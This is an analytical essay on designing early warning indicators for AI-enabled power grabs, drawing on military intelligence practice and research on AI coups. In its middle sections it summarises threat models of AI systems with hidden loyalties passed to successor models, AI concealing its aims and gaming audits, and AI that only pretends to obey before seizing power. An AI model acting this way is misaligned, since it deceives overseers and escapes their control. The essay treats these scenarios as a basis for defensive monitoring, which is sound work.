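# Designing early warning indicators for AI-enabled concentration of power

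## What early warning is and why it is proposed for AI and power

In intelligence work, early warning means working out what an opponent would have to do before an attack, watching for those steps, and alerting someone who can respond while there is still time. The practice developed largely after the Second World War. *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo 2002), a textbook by an analyst who specialised in the subject for the US government from 1949 to 1980, dates the first formal lists of such steps to about 1948, when American agencies began writing down what the Soviet Union might do before starting a war. Researchers and funders now propose something similar for the danger that a small group might use advanced artificial intelligence to get its way over everyone else without effective checks. They call that outcome concentration of power, and they call a deliberate, illegitimate attempt to bring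 it about a power grab.

The case for early warning is that AI-enabled concentration of power might be hard to undo. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, a call for grant applications that closed in July 2026, points out that authoritarian rule can end when leaders age and die, when foreign powers intervene, or when citizens rebel. A regime that relies on sufficiently advanced AI might withstand all of these. If so, an attempt to seize power has to be detected while courts, legislatures, the press and ordinary employees can still stop it. Longview thinks it plausible that hard-to-reverse steps could occur within five years, but acknowledges that it has no detailed forecasts of how events would unfold.

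Nobody has tested a list of warning signs against an AI-enabled power grab. The existing evidence comes from related subjects: military warning, coup forecasting, the psychology of judgement and some early frameworks for AI.

### The vocabulary

Grabo distinguishes indicators from indications, which outsiders tend to confuse. An indicator is a step that an adversary "should or may take in preparation for hostilities", and an indication is information that the step is actually under way. If we extend the terms beyond war, an indicator is any development, named in advance, that one would expect if a given threat were in preparation, and an indication is evidence that the development has occurred. Grabo likes the word "indication" because it implies less than certainty. An indication may be a confirmed fact, a fragment of a report, a photograph, or the absence of something expected.

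A small example illustrates the remaining terms. A tenant suspects that her landlord is about to sell the house. She lists the signs she would expect to notice first: an estate agent taking photographs, a surveyor on the roof, or a refusal to renew leases for more than a few months. These are her indicators. A neighbour then mentions a man with a camera in the stairwell. This is an indication, though a weak one until somebody learns who he was.

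How seriously she should take the man with the camera depends partly on the base rate, meaning how often houses like hers change hands in an ordinary year. It also depends on how diagnostic the sighting is, that is, how much more common such sightings are when a sale is coming than when it is not. Agents seldom photograph houses that aren't being sold, so a confirmed agent is strong evidence of a sale. Fresh paint in the hall is almost no evidence, because landlords paint halls anyway. If she signs for another flat and the house never goes on the market, she has acted on a false alarm. If the notice to quit arrives and she had no inkling of it, or found out only the evening before, that is a miss. Lead time is the interval between a usable warning and the point when it is too late to act on it, perhaps because other people have taken every affordable flat nearby.

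### Strategic and tactical warning

Strategic warning is notice that a threat is developing. Tactical warning is notice that an attack is imminent or already under way. According to Grabo, strategic warning can come weeks or months ahead and does not indicate whether an attack is imminent, while tactical warning in the strict sense is the job of the front-line commander or radar operator. Grabo admits that the line blurs. For example, Soviet troops entered Czechoslovakia on the night of 20 August 1968, and it is unclear whether a warning issued early that afternoon would have been strategic or tactical.

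*The Warning Renaissance* (Proctor, 2024), a monograph for the US National Intelligence University, found surprisingly little consensus among professionals on what warning is. It recommends phasing out both terms because different offices use them in contradictory ways. The contrast between them is still useful for AI because it reflects what the recipient of a warning can do about it. Proctor describes a model from the US Defense Warning Network, the Pentagon's warning apparatus, in which the room for preventive decisions shrinks as a threat becomes more likely and less ambiguous. Evidence that a group is already using AI systems to override a legislature might leave only hours to respond, or no time at all, whereas evidence that the conditions for such a move are forming could arrive while a new law, an audit or a board vote might still change them.

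Proctor also cites the scholars Uri Bar-Joseph and Rose McDermott, who see the first task of strategic warning as telling leaders that their deterrence has stopped working. The idea applies quite well to power grabs. Long before anyone attempts one, it may be useful to know that the checks that used to discourage an attempt have stopped working.

Early warnings seem to be unavoidably ambiguous. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, an article from the US Army War College, opens with a planning session at which American officers tried to define an unmistakable indicator of impending war. Each officer proposed one and the others contested it. After more than 90 minutes the argument was only growing more bitter, even though the officers had centuries of examples to draw on. Grabo calls a warning a hypothesis that "can be neither confirmed nor refuted until it is too late". Anyone monitoring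 AI and power who waited for an unmistakable sign would probably wait too long.

### Capability and intent

Proctor reports that most writers on warning treat a threat as an actor's capability combined with its intent. In *Introducing the Kinetic Predictive Analytic Technique*, Batchelder (2022) uses the example of an armoured brigade to show how capability can be evidence of intent. The brigade is a static capability while parked in its garrison, but when it moves towards a border it becomes a capability in action, which is a far better guide to what its commanders intend.

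Grabo goes further and argues that an extraordinary military build-up is often the best single evidence of intent, since states do not ordinarily spend so much on forces they don't expect to use. Her example is the German High Command in the spring of 1944, when Allied forces were massing in Britain. It would have been absurd for the Germans to see this build-up and conclude that they could not judge Allied intentions. She acknowledges that capability is not easy to measure. American intelligence underestimated the North Korean build-up before the attack of June 1950, and in the 1950s it considerably overestimated the Soviet missile force.

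With AI, a build-up is much weaker evidence of intent. The OECD's *Analysis Warns of AI Infrastructure Concentration Risks* (2026), an entry in the intergovernmental organisation's log of AI incidents and hazards, summarises press articles about computing infrastructure gathering in the hands of a few large technology companies. It records a risk of future harm if someone abuses that control, but no specific harm so far. Unlike an invasion fleet, which has one purpose, a data centre earns money from customers, so a company that wants only profit builds much the same thing as one that plans to abuse it. There is no threat without this capability, but on its own it barely helps to distinguish the two companies. Proctor quotes the intelligence scholar Mark Lowenthal's related complaint that in cyberspace the issue of capabilities "has basically disappeared".

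Intent can also fail as a guide, because there may be none to find. Zershaaneh Qureshi presents the view of Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, that AI could concentrate power to an extreme degree without a coup or any dramatic moment. Hadshar worries that checks and balances evolved over centuries to work at human speed, and that people with vast AI workforces might bypass them. Proctor describes a school of intelligence analysts who argue more generally that complex systems can produce dangerous behaviour that nobody planned. A list of background conditions would catch gradual changes that a list of only a plotter's preparations would miss, but some of those conditions would be present nearly all the time.

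### What Longview asked for, and what exists

Longview's request covered twelve priority areas, with typical grants of $100,000 to $2 million a year. In the second area, "situation monitoring", Longview wants someone to track significant changes in the relationship between governments and frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. This includes both formal and informal dealings, especially where one party applies pressure or the parties intend to keep an agreement secret. Longview also wants to know how governments actually use AI in critical functions and which regulations or internal policies guide that use. Finally, it wants someone to track the frontier companies' own internal policies and patterns of use, which may change without much notice.

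Longview suggests independent teams that work with open-source intelligence (information anyone can lawfully obtain) or legal analysis. The two audiences it names are "defenders", who must be able to react quickly, and the public, which can check powerful organisations only if it knows what is going on.

The funder supports the work because the people involved will probably try to hide the most important developments, and outsiders may fail to distinguish the rest from noise. Secrecy leaves analysts short of evidence, so they need access through disclosure rules, auditors or insiders. When they have plenty of evidence but most of it is meaningless, they need to know which signs are diagnostic. An open-source team is better placed to deal with noise than with secrecy, because a private understanding between a minister and a chief executive, for example, leaves few public traces.

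In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs call the recent dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of War a "warning shot". Perhaps it was, but governments also quarrel with their suppliers in ordinary years, and a public quarrel means that somebody objected and outsiders heard about it. Whether the dispute counts as an indication depends on what the observer had listed beforehand and how often such disputes occur when nobody is planning a power grab. Longview's three subjects are places to look, but someone still has to work out which changes in those places to expect from people preparing a power grab and seldom from anyone else.

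It is unclear whether anyone has taken up the task. Longview's page for the request still listed no grantees on 26 November 2026, and searches of the press and the open web found no monitor funded through it, though one may exist unannounced.

The closest funded work comes from an earlier programme, Future of Life Institute's *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*, which reviewed applications in 2024 and made 13 awards from a budget of up to $4 million. One team is to develop a risk index of how AI enables power concentration under every type of government, including mature democracies. The news organisations CalMatters and The Markup plan datasets that map influence over AI development, and will extend an existing tool to track AI companies' campaign contributions and lobbying. Formation Research is to build a model that forecasts the probability of different "lock-in" scenarios,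 in which a structure of power becomes fixed for a long time. All of this could feed a warning system, but neither the index nor the lobbying database comes with a threshold for raising an alarm or a person responsible for receiving it.

The OECD's log is a permanent monitor, but it covers AI incidents and hazards of every kind and does not look for preparations. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, comes closer to early warning in its method. It argues for monitoring AI behaviour that nobody can fully explain, under the heading "Indications and Warning", the old Pentagon name for early warning. However, its argument concerns the danger that AI systems escape human control, not the danger that people use AI systems they control to gain power.

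### How the AI case differs from the military one

There may be no past AI-enabled power grab to learn from. Grabo's colleagues could notice changes by comparing new activity with earlier wars, Soviet military doctrine and years of routine behaviour, and she recommends using history and precedent to judge probability. Her definition of an indicator includes both "known" and "theoretical" steps, but for an AI-enabled power grab all the steps are theoretical. Nobody can check whether a proposed indicator came before earlier cases, or count how many cases there were. Coups and self-coups, in which leaders already in office seize unlawful powers, can serve as substitutes, but anyone who uses them has to argue that they resemble an AI-enabled power grab.

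The lack of precedent is not a reason to think the risk is low. Grabo observes that American officials had thought the North Korean attack of 1950 and the closing of the Berlin sector border in 1961 were improbable. In her view both had been very likely, and the officials "did not know this".

The other difference is that with AI, the suspect may be one's own government or a lawful company, so the official who receives the warning could be its subject. Grabo restricts warning intelligence to hostile states, conflicts abroad that affect US security, and terrorism, so the adversary is outside the group that needs the warning.

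Innocent explanations are also far more common. Companies guard trade secrets and governments classify documents for good reasons, much as the landlord in the example may keep quiet about a sale he has every right to make, so secrecy is weak evidence of wrongdoing. A wrong accusation could also harm a legitimate business or an elected administration. Longview seems aware of this risk, since it bars partisan proposals and warns applicants that others could misinterpret or politicise work in the area.

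### The parts of a warning system

Early warning involves getting policymakers to act on a threat as well as detecting it. In the autumn of 1950, during the Korean War, United Nations forces under General Douglas MacArthur were advancing north towards the Yalu, the river on the Chinese border. They first encountered Chinese troops in Korea on about 26 October. On 15 November the responsible intelligence committee in Washington reached a judgement that, in Grabo's reading, gave substantial warning of a major Chinese intervention. In the eleven days before the Chinese offensive on 26 November, nobody ordered a halt to the advance or prepared defences against the possibility. Grabo still counts this as a failure of warning, because for her a warning does not exist until the policymaker has received it and knows that he has, and its ultimate purpose is action.

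Proctor cites a CIA study that describes warning as a "fragile chain", which can fail if any link breaks. For AI and power, the chain begins with an account of how a few people could use AI to take or keep control. Analysts derive indicators from that account, and someone must be in a position to observe them. Each observation must then be weighed, considering the base rate and how diagnostic it is. The people assessing the evidence may explain away real warning signs or see plots where there are none. Someone must also decide how much evidence justifies an alarm, given the harm that false alarms and missed threats can do. Finally, the warning must reach someone who is able and willing to act and is not the person under suspicion.

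## The routes by which AI could put power in few hands

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives a detailed account of how a few people could use AI to seize a state. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI. The report argues that dictators ordinarily depend on soldiers, civil servants and a workforce, who can refuse, desert or strike. If AI could do their work, a ruler would no longer need their consent.

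Forethought considers AI well beyond what existed in April 2025. The systems would outperform the best human experts at weapons design, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking, and could run robots good enough to replace soldiers. Much of the danger would come from how many copies could run at once. Forethought estimates that one AI project could run one to ten billion copies by 2030, assuming each could do a person's work with no more computation than a human brain performs. Each copy could work all 8,760 hours of the year, about five times as many as an employee, so the project would have the labour of five to fifty billion people. If a copy needed a thousand times as much computation, the project could run only one to ten million, which is still more than the number of soldiers in most armies.

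### Loyalty and access

Forethought identifies three developments that would make a coup more likely. Leaders could replace their staff with AI that is openly loyal to them, someone could build AI with a secret loyalty, or a few people could gain exclusive access to the most capable systems.

An AI system is loyal to a leader if it carries out the leader's orders even when they conflict with the law or with anyone else's instructions. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country buys robot soldiers while tension with a rival is rising. The head of state insists that they obey the commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first, so in some circumstances the robots will carry out illegal orders. This can happen without anyone planning a coup, because, as Forethought notes, leaders have everyday reasons to want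 obedient systems whether or not they ever mean to seize power.

It is also hard to specify what the robots should do instead. In a constitutional crisis, authorities may disagree about what is legal, and an AI system may have too little information to judge. Developers could train it to refuse whenever it is uncertain, but that would make it much less useful for legitimate work.

A system with a secret loyalty would appear to serve its institution while working for someone else. Forethought thinks the most likely culprit is an executive at a leading AI company. In its scenario, she replaces her engineers with AI systems that obey her and tells them to build the next generation with a hidden loyalty to her. Each generation passes the loyalty on to its successors, and eventually the armed forces deploy one of these systems.

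Secretly giving a prominent AI system hidden aims was not practical when Forethought wrote. Researchers had shown that an AI system could hide its aims until it had a chance to act on them, but the deception was basic and easy to discover. Doing this in a prominent system would also have taken so much technical work that colleagues would probably have noticed. Automated AI research could replace the colleagues who would notice. Detection methods may improve too, but auditors' success will depend heavily on whether they have AI as good as the company's and can examine a model's training data and internal workings. Inspecting a system only when the military buys it might be too late, because compromised systems inside the company could already have put great effort into making it pass the tests.

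Fewer projects could have access to the best AI, and fewer people within each project. The number of leading projects may shrink because training costs keep rising, because the first project to automate its own research pulls ahead of the rest, or because a government merges several projects for security. Inside a project, safety rules may keep dangerous capabilities away from the public and most employees, while the chief executive or a senior official demands an exemption. Companies were already using models internally for months before releasing them. That lag matters little while progress is slow, but it could lead to an enormous gap in capabilities once AI speeds up AI research. In April 2025, no rule required developers to disclose what their internal models could do, so outsiders might not have known how large the gap was.

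Each of these developments makes the others easier. An executive with an obedient AI workforce can use it to build secret loyalties into other AI systems, and a head of state with exclusive access to a superhuman adviser can ask it how to get loyal systems into the army. Forethought's longest scenario combines all three. The fictional head of a centralised US project replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, has them build a hidden loyalty into everything the project makes, and waits while the military deploys those products. When he falls out with the president, he orders combat robots to surround the White House.

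### Paths to a coup

The most direct route is a flawed command structure. If military AI obeys one person regardless of the law, that person can order a coup. If the AI has secret loyalties, the order can come from someone outside the chain of command, such as the developer. Hacking doesn't depend on whom the AI obeys. A group with far better cyber capabilities than anyone else might find vulnerabilities in many military systems at once, disable some and take over the rest.

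A group could also build its own force in secret. With enough AI labour, it could design and produce autonomous weapons without employing people who might expose the plan. Forethought argues that plotters in all these cases might need only a fraction of a country's military strength, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions. But those coups succeeded where the plotters could keep other forces from intervening, and it is unclear whether human officers would also stand aside if robots were taking over their capital.

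The remaining path is a conventional coup, or democratic backsliding, in which an elected leader dismantles democratic checks from within. AI would help by producing propaganda and giving advice, such as where constitutional safeguards are legally weak. The leader would still need some people to cooperate, but might become much better at winning people over or working around them.

To derive indicators from these paths, an analyst has to identify the steps they share. The state military has to deploy autonomous systems before anyone can exploit a flawed command structure, activate a secret loyalty or hack the systems. The other two paths, a secret build-up and a conventional coup, do not require this deployment. Monitoring only military deployment would therefore miss these two, though it would cover the first three quite well.

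### Estimates for the routes

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong that also appeared in Forethought's newsletter, estimates a roughly 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, arrives this century and that developers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people in control of them intend. A reader who thinks there is a 50% chance that both conditions hold would put the overall risk at about 11.5% (0.5 × 23%), plus whatever risk remains if either condition fails.

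Forethought argues that plotters might attempt a coup with AI systems that only pretend to obey them. The coup might succeed for a while, until the systems seized power themselves.

Most of the 23% comes from routes that involve a head of government. The two largest are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and a democratic head of government teaming up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8%, roughly a third of the total. The main reason nonplus gives for this smaller share is that officials in the company's own government can notice the company's growing strength and intervene.

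These numbers combine the author's gut estimates with the results of a simple model, whose inputs were more detailed gut estimates. The ranges are wide, and the numbers cover the whole future, so turning them into yearly rates would take further assumptions. The argument behind the 8% is easier to assess than the figure. It holds if the government can see what capabilities the company has, but Forethought's concern about hidden capabilities is a reason to doubt that it can. A government that relied on the company for its own AI might also hesitate to act.

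If the ranking is roughly right, a monitor that looked only at AI companies would miss most of the problem. The route through an autocracy would need a different kind of monitor, because a ruler who already faces no effective checks at home does not need a coup. The steps to watch for would mostly be his country gaining on its rivals.

### Concentration without a plot

Power could also become concentrated without anyone trying to seize it. *Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025) argues that automation could reduce the value of human labour while giving small groups large AI workforces. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation that published the article, Hadshar imagines a United States that still holds elections. The candidate who offers voters the nicest material benefits wins, and people go along with it because they are getting rich. Meanwhile, a handful of oligarchs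 decide on foreign policy and investment, and shape what everyone else reads and believes. Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar, reports that she thinks whether elections still matter might become a more important political question than who wins them.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on people's participation. For example, a government that relies on taxes from wages has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated. If most revenue came from AI companies and AI did most of the state's work, the government would have less reason to do so, even if citizens kept all their legal rights. In this account, humans in general may lose influence without any small group gaining it, so the end point need not be a concentration of power. But the early steps are much the same, since in both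 accounts officials and employers come to need other people less.

The authors also have different outcomes in mind. Forethought is concerned with the illegitimate seizure of a state, while nonplus sets a threshold of 25 people and asks whether they control the future of humanity. Stead and Hobbs are concerned with both unprecedented power in the hands of very few people and the disempowerment of the majority, and they want AI to uphold pluralist values and the institutions that protect them.

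The definition of concentrated power affects what would count as a success for a warning system. A president who uses AI to cancel elections in a mid-sized country has staged a coup but does not control humanity's future, while Hadshar's oligarchs might control it without a coup. Both cases qualify if concentration of power means that a small group can get its way without effective checks. Today's distribution of power is still a long way from a few people controlling humanity's future. Hadshar points out that no country earns more than a quarter of global GDP, no company earns as much as 1%, and over two billion people live in electoral democracies.

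### Doubts about feasibility

Forethought acknowledges that all of its risk factors depend on AI much more capable than the systems of April 2025. Both kinds of loyalty matter most once governments and militaries have deployed AI widely, and robots that match people at every physical task require significant technological progress. Forethought expects militaries to be cautious and the public to scrutinise military and government systems closely, but says that war, or the fear of falling behind a rival, could end that caution early.

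In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, Gunitsky (2026) summarises an article he wrote with the security expert Bruce Schneier, and questions whether a ruler can escape dependence on other people at all. They accept that AI offers autocrats a way out of an old dilemma, in which capable subordinates are dangerous and loyal ones are often incompetent. However, they argue that the systems need engineers to build, maintain and retrain them, and that a ruler cannot evaluate the engineers' work. The engineers decide which threats the ruler sees, and in a crisis they could make a deal with a challenger and delay the alerts by a few hours. Gunitsky and Schneier call them "digital praetorians", after the Roman guard that protected emperors and eventually auctioned the empire.

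This objection holds only while AI systems need human engineers. Gunitsky thinks they will need them for the foreseeable future, though he mentions a prominent AI researcher who expects full autonomy soon. In Forethought's scenarios, AI takes over AI development, so a ruler would no longer depend on the engineers. Even if Gunitsky is right, and a ruler who depends on thirty engineers is less secure than one who depends on nobody, a very small group would still hold power over the rest of the population.

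Two of Gunitsky's examples show how other people can obstruct a leader before automation is complete. In China, a system called Zero Trust compared records from over 150 government databases and singled out 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began rolling it back in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored. The second example is foreign suppliers, from whom most autocracies have to rent frontier AI because they cannot build it themselves. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and Anthropic shut them off for every customer until the department lifted the controls on 30 June. A ruler whose police relied on rented models could lose access to those models overnight. This would not constrain a US leader in the same way, since the leading American developers are under US jurisdiction.

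Other sceptics focus on government use of AI for repression. Feldstein (2026), in *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, agrees that AI gives authoritarian leaders scale, speed and efficiency, but finds that it also helps citizens organise and makes corruption much harder to hide. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, also reject the idea that AI is a silver bullet for authoritarians. These arguments are strongest when governments and citizens have similar tools. They have little bearing on cases of exclusive access, in which the government has systems that its citizens cannot use.

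### A head of government with loyal AI

Forethought describes a scenario in which a popular president announces that AI systems will work throughout the executive branch. The president demands that the systems prioritize presidential directives and check legality only minimally. Newspapers object and officials resign, but the president continues, and the judiciary, under pressure, lets the automation proceed. The table extends this scenario into a full chain of steps that ends in a self-coup. A step is necessary if this route fails without it.

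| Step | Role in this route | Also part of normal government? |
|---|---|---|
| Developers build AI that can do the work of officials, police and soldiers | Necessary | Yes, as ordinary technical progress |
| The president deploys it in ministries and the armed forces | Necessary | Yes, to save money or improve services |
| A supplier builds the systems so that presidential orders override the law | Necessary | Only in part: officials follow directives, but within the law |
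| People who could refuse an unlawful order leave the posts that matter | Necessary | Yes, as job cuts and reorganisation |
| Courts and the legislature fail to stop the deployment or correct its terms | Necessary | Yes: they often defer to the executive |
| An emergency shortens testing and debate | Optional | Yes, in wars and disasters |
| The president gains access to better AI advice than opponents have | Optional | Yes, up to a point: governments keep some tools secret |
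| The government uses AI to monitor and censor political opponents | Optional | No, although lawful surveillance of suspects is normal |
| The president gives an unlawful order, such as detaining legislators, and the systems carry it out | Necessary | No |
| AI replaces strikers and the president's own allies | Optional for the seizure, important for entrenchment | Rarely |

Governments also take most of the necessary steps for good reasons. In Gunitsky's account, the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced a plan this year to hand half of the federal government's operations to autonomous AI agents within two years. A Russian minister said last year that AI could replace half of the country's officials. Both statements cover the deployment and staffing steps of the chain, but an official who only wanted a cheaper bureaucracy might say the same thing.

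The unlawful order is unmistakable, but it comes so late that a warning based on it might leave no time to act. Of the earlier necessary steps, the terms on which the supplier builds the systems most clearly distinguish the dangerous president from the innocent one. Both want software that does what the elected government asks, but only the dangerous one needs it to keep obeying after a court has ruled against her. These terms are not conclusive evidence, because developers in a hurry may not settle whether the software should obey after such a ruling. As in the robot soldiers scenario, a president who had no plans may then discover an opportunity.

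The supplier's role in the chain also helps explain why an alliance between a democratic leader and an AI company is among the largest routes in the November 2026 estimates. A president who cannot build advanced AI needs a company that will supply it on those terms, willingly or under pressure. If several independent companies supply the armed forces, as Forethought recommends, the president has to win over more of them or control only part of the force.

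The optional steps, such as an emergency or censorship, would make the president's task easier or quicker, but a president could complete the chain without them, so their absence is not reassuring. A president could also avoid the unlawful order by having a compliant legislature change the law first. Each act would then be legal when it happened, and the route would resemble backsliding, with no single moment at which the coup took place.

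## How intelligence services build an indicator list

By 1959, the United States had an office for foreseeing a Soviet attack, the National Indications Center, with a staff of 25. *The Monitoring of War Indicators*, Patton's article for the CIA's in-house journal, describes how the staff screened reports for a committee of senior officers. The committee met weekly in quiet times, but in a crisis it could get a conclusion to the White House in under an hour. The staff knew what to look for because they had drawn up lists of indicators in advance.

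To build an indicator list, analysts state a hypothesis, work out what preparations would be needed if it were true, and describe each preparation as an observable event. They then rank the events by how well they distinguish the hypothesis from alternatives, assign people to watch for them, record what is normal, and decide when to revise the list.

### From a hypothesis to observable events

Patton wanted warning analysts to assume that the Soviet Union was looking for a good moment to attack, that it would try to achieve surprise, perhaps during a period of calm, and that it might decide to attack before it had the forces Americans considered necessary. He accepted that any of these assumptions could be wrong in a given case, and wanted officers to keep them in mind without being ruled by them. An officer who kept them in mind would treat every military exercise as a possible rehearsal.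 The danger is that officers will look for an attack that nobody is planning, as the KGB's RYAN programme did when it spent much of the 1980s searching for signs of a Western nuclear attack.

The hypothesis also has to be specific enough to have necessary steps, because analysts derive the indicators from those steps. They can list the necessary steps for "The president is preparing to stay in office unlawfully with the help of AI systems that obey her", but not for "Somebody may misuse AI".

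Patton defines an indicator as a major action that the Soviets must take before they are ready for war, which is stricter than Grabo's "should or may". Grabo recommends three sources for identifying these actions. The first is logic and long precedent, which show that any army must at least supply its forces, move or alert them, and order them to attack. The second is the adversary's military doctrine, which makes the list more specific. The third is how the adversary behaved in a recent crisis, preferably one that ended in war, because otherwise analysts can't be sure which of its actions were real preparations. The agencies refined their lists after the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 because they had watched Soviet forces mobilise in earnest.

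Of logic, doctrine and a recent crisis, only logic is fully available as a source of indicators for an AI-enabled power grab. Written rules, such as a company's policy on internal use of its models or a government's procurement regulations, can partly substitute for doctrine, and ordinary coups can partly substitute for a recent crisis.

An indicator is useful only if somebody can recognise it. Grabo explains that analysts might break "mobilization of manpower" into a dozen or more specific actions. Patton's office planned separate lists for particular observers. Embassy staff in Moscow might notice on their way to work that some underground stations had closed and fire engines were missing from their usual places, which could support a suspicion that civil defence preparations were well advanced. Another list covered what a traveller could see from a train window. According to the CIA's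 *Study in Indications Methodology*, the Center's revised general list contained 123 types of action. One of these, "Active reconnaissance by aircraft, submarines or surface vessels", became an indication when a Soviet Tu-95 flew over the American carrier *Constellation*.

Nobody can observe that the president wants obedient software, but a procurement lawyer could recognise a contract that requires an AI system to carry out presidential directives even after a court has blocked them. The indicator should go on the list even if the contract is secret. Grabo keeps items that nobody expects to detect, because collectors sometimes get lucky. Patton's lists also included minor signs that, if several appeared together, would be evidence of a major step nobody could see directly.

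### Ranking the indicators

Patton asked which steps would follow only, or most likely, from a decision to go to war. In effect, he was asking how diagnostic each step is, though he did not try to quantify this with a likelihood ratio. His rough guide was urgency and cost, since a state seldom takes hurried, expensive steps unless it is committed to war. The guide works less well in a crisis, when a government that fears attack also alerts its forces. Patton listed the difference between precaution and preparation among the questions his office was trying to answer.

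He also sorted indicators into four stages, from long-range to immediate, hoping the stage would show how close war was. Grabo reports that most lists later dropped this distinction. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had moved to the border in early May and waited there for over three months. One regiment reportedly received its ammunition on 9 May, a step that normally comes just before an attack, and then had to give it back. In Hungary in 1956, by contrast, the Soviets made all their preparations in a few days. Analysts removed some long-range steps from the lists altogether, such as a programme to build submarines, because they were so remote from any particular war.

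An indicator list for AI-enabled concentration of power should probably avoid stages too. A president might acquire obedient AI years before she thinks of misusing it, and then need only days to do so. An analyst who had filed the purchase contract under "long-range" would badly overestimate how much time was left.

### Observers, revisions and a record of normal

Every collector in the field was supposed to have the indicator list, but Grabo writes that some never received it and others just filed it in the safe. Collectors needed to know exactly what to look for in their own area, and to be excused from routine requests when something ominous began. Patton proposed a national directory naming who was responsible for every subject, however minor. He also wanted to prepare extra requests and riskier missions in advance, for use only during an alert. Whenever a major indicator appeared, his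 office told collectors which others to expect with it.

An AI monitor could copy this arrangement on a small scale. For example, an auditor might read new government AI contracts every quarter, under an agreement that lets her interview the supplier's engineers if she finds a suspicious clause. Without that agreement, she might spend her remaining time negotiating for access.

Indicator lists also go out of date, often quickly, according to Patton, who says his office had not yet produced anything satisfactory for missiles. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, a later handbook of analytic methods, warns that modern threats involve groups that can change faster than the people monitoring them. AI products change within months, so it makes sense to set a revision date when writing the list and to describe systems by what they do instead of by product name.

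Finally, analysts need a record of normal activity. Patton suggested routinely monitoring selected targets just to detect change, even if the targets were unimportant in themselves. Such a record is hard to create after suspicion has arisen. For example, analysts can't easily tell whether a contract's terms are unusual unless they have already collected ordinary contracts.

Grabo is wary of official assurances that everything is normal. She writes that they are usually correct, but only because things are normal about 95 percent of the time, and an analyst with no information would do as well. In 1962 the Soviet Union sent thousands of troops and entire missile regiments to Cuba, and not even a rumour of their movement within the Soviet Union reached the West. American intelligence depended almost entirely on what it saw at sea and in Cuba. A lack of indications is therefore reassuring only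 if observers would have noticed the preparations.

### Why analysts don't score the list

Grabo writes that ticking off items on an indicator list "has never produced warning, and it never will". The CIA's *Watchman for All Seasons* is less absolute. It describes an ideal in which the analyst totals the positive and negative indicators to get a rough measure of how ready the enemy is to attack, but adds that in reality reading the signs is not that clear or easy.

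The total number of indicators observed depends partly on what observers can see. Even a major crisis may involve only a small fraction of the actions on a comprehensive list, and a good collection system will detect only a fraction of those. A low total may therefore mean either that little is happening or that little is visible. A high total can also mislead, because one event may match several entries and some entries are common in peacetime.

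Patton considered a more sophisticated version that people had suggested, which was to give each report a code and a weight and feed it into an electronic device. The device would return a "temperature" and predict the place and time of danger. His office hesitated because many of the reports were uncertain, and the weights, which would only reflect somebody's immediate judgement, were even more uncertain. Modern computers would solve the storage problem, but the weights would still be uncertain.

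Patton looked for a pattern of activity consistent with some stage of preparation for war. Grabo's preferred tool for finding such patterns is a chronology. Analysts enter every relevant fact, report and rumour under the date the event happened, which may be weeks before anyone heard of it, and mark the doubtful ones. They also enter their own side's actions, because these may explain what the adversary did. The chronology may show that seemingly unrelated events started in the same week.

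Critics complained that the method made every oddity look ominous and connected to every other. Grabo concedes that this can happen when analysts include everything they find, but she replies that after a crisis, people nearly always judge more of the information relevant than they did at the time. However, this observation comes from crises that happened. To know how well a cluster of oddities predicts a crisis, someone would also have to count the clusters that appeared in quiet years, when no crisis followed.

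Grabo suggests that the greatest benefit of a list may come from writing it, because analysts have to think through in detail what the adversary would do. As they write it, specialists who know how the adversary's forces work exchange knowledge with specialists in warning. Few people understand all three of government procurement, AI training and constitutional law, so a list for AI-enabled concentration of power might be worth writing for this exchange alone.

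### What tests of structured techniques found

Indicator lists are one of several "structured analytic techniques", step-by-step procedures meant to make analysts' reasoning explicit and reduce bias. American agencies adopted these techniques much more widely after the intelligence failures over Iraqi weapons of mass destruction. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a 2016 report by Artner, Girven and Bruce for the research organisation RAND, found that the agencies had made little effort to check whether the techniques worked.

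The best-tested of these techniques is analysis of competing hypotheses, or ACH. The analyst lists the plausible explanations, compares each piece of evidence with every one of them, and concentrates on evidence that counts against an explanation. Artner and colleagues cite two controlled experiments from a study published in 2000. Structured hypothesis testing markedly improved accuracy in one and made little difference in the other. In a 2004 experiment, ACH reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, but only among participants without a professional background in intelligence.

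Later experiments were no more encouraging. In *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) gave a probability task to analysts from a single cohort. Some had recently trained in ACH and used it on the task, while the others had no such training. The ACH group was marginally less accurate. Its probabilities were also less coherent, meaning they were less consistent with basic rules, such as that the chances of all possible answers add up to 100%. In 2020 Karvetski and Mandel gave 227 participants six cases with evidence of varying reliability, and the ACH group again showed no advantage in coherence.

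Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) point out in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* that ACH can diverge from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, when some explanations are much more probable than others from the start. This limitation matters for rare events such as power grabs, because an innocent explanation for suspicious activity is nearly always much more probable at the outset.

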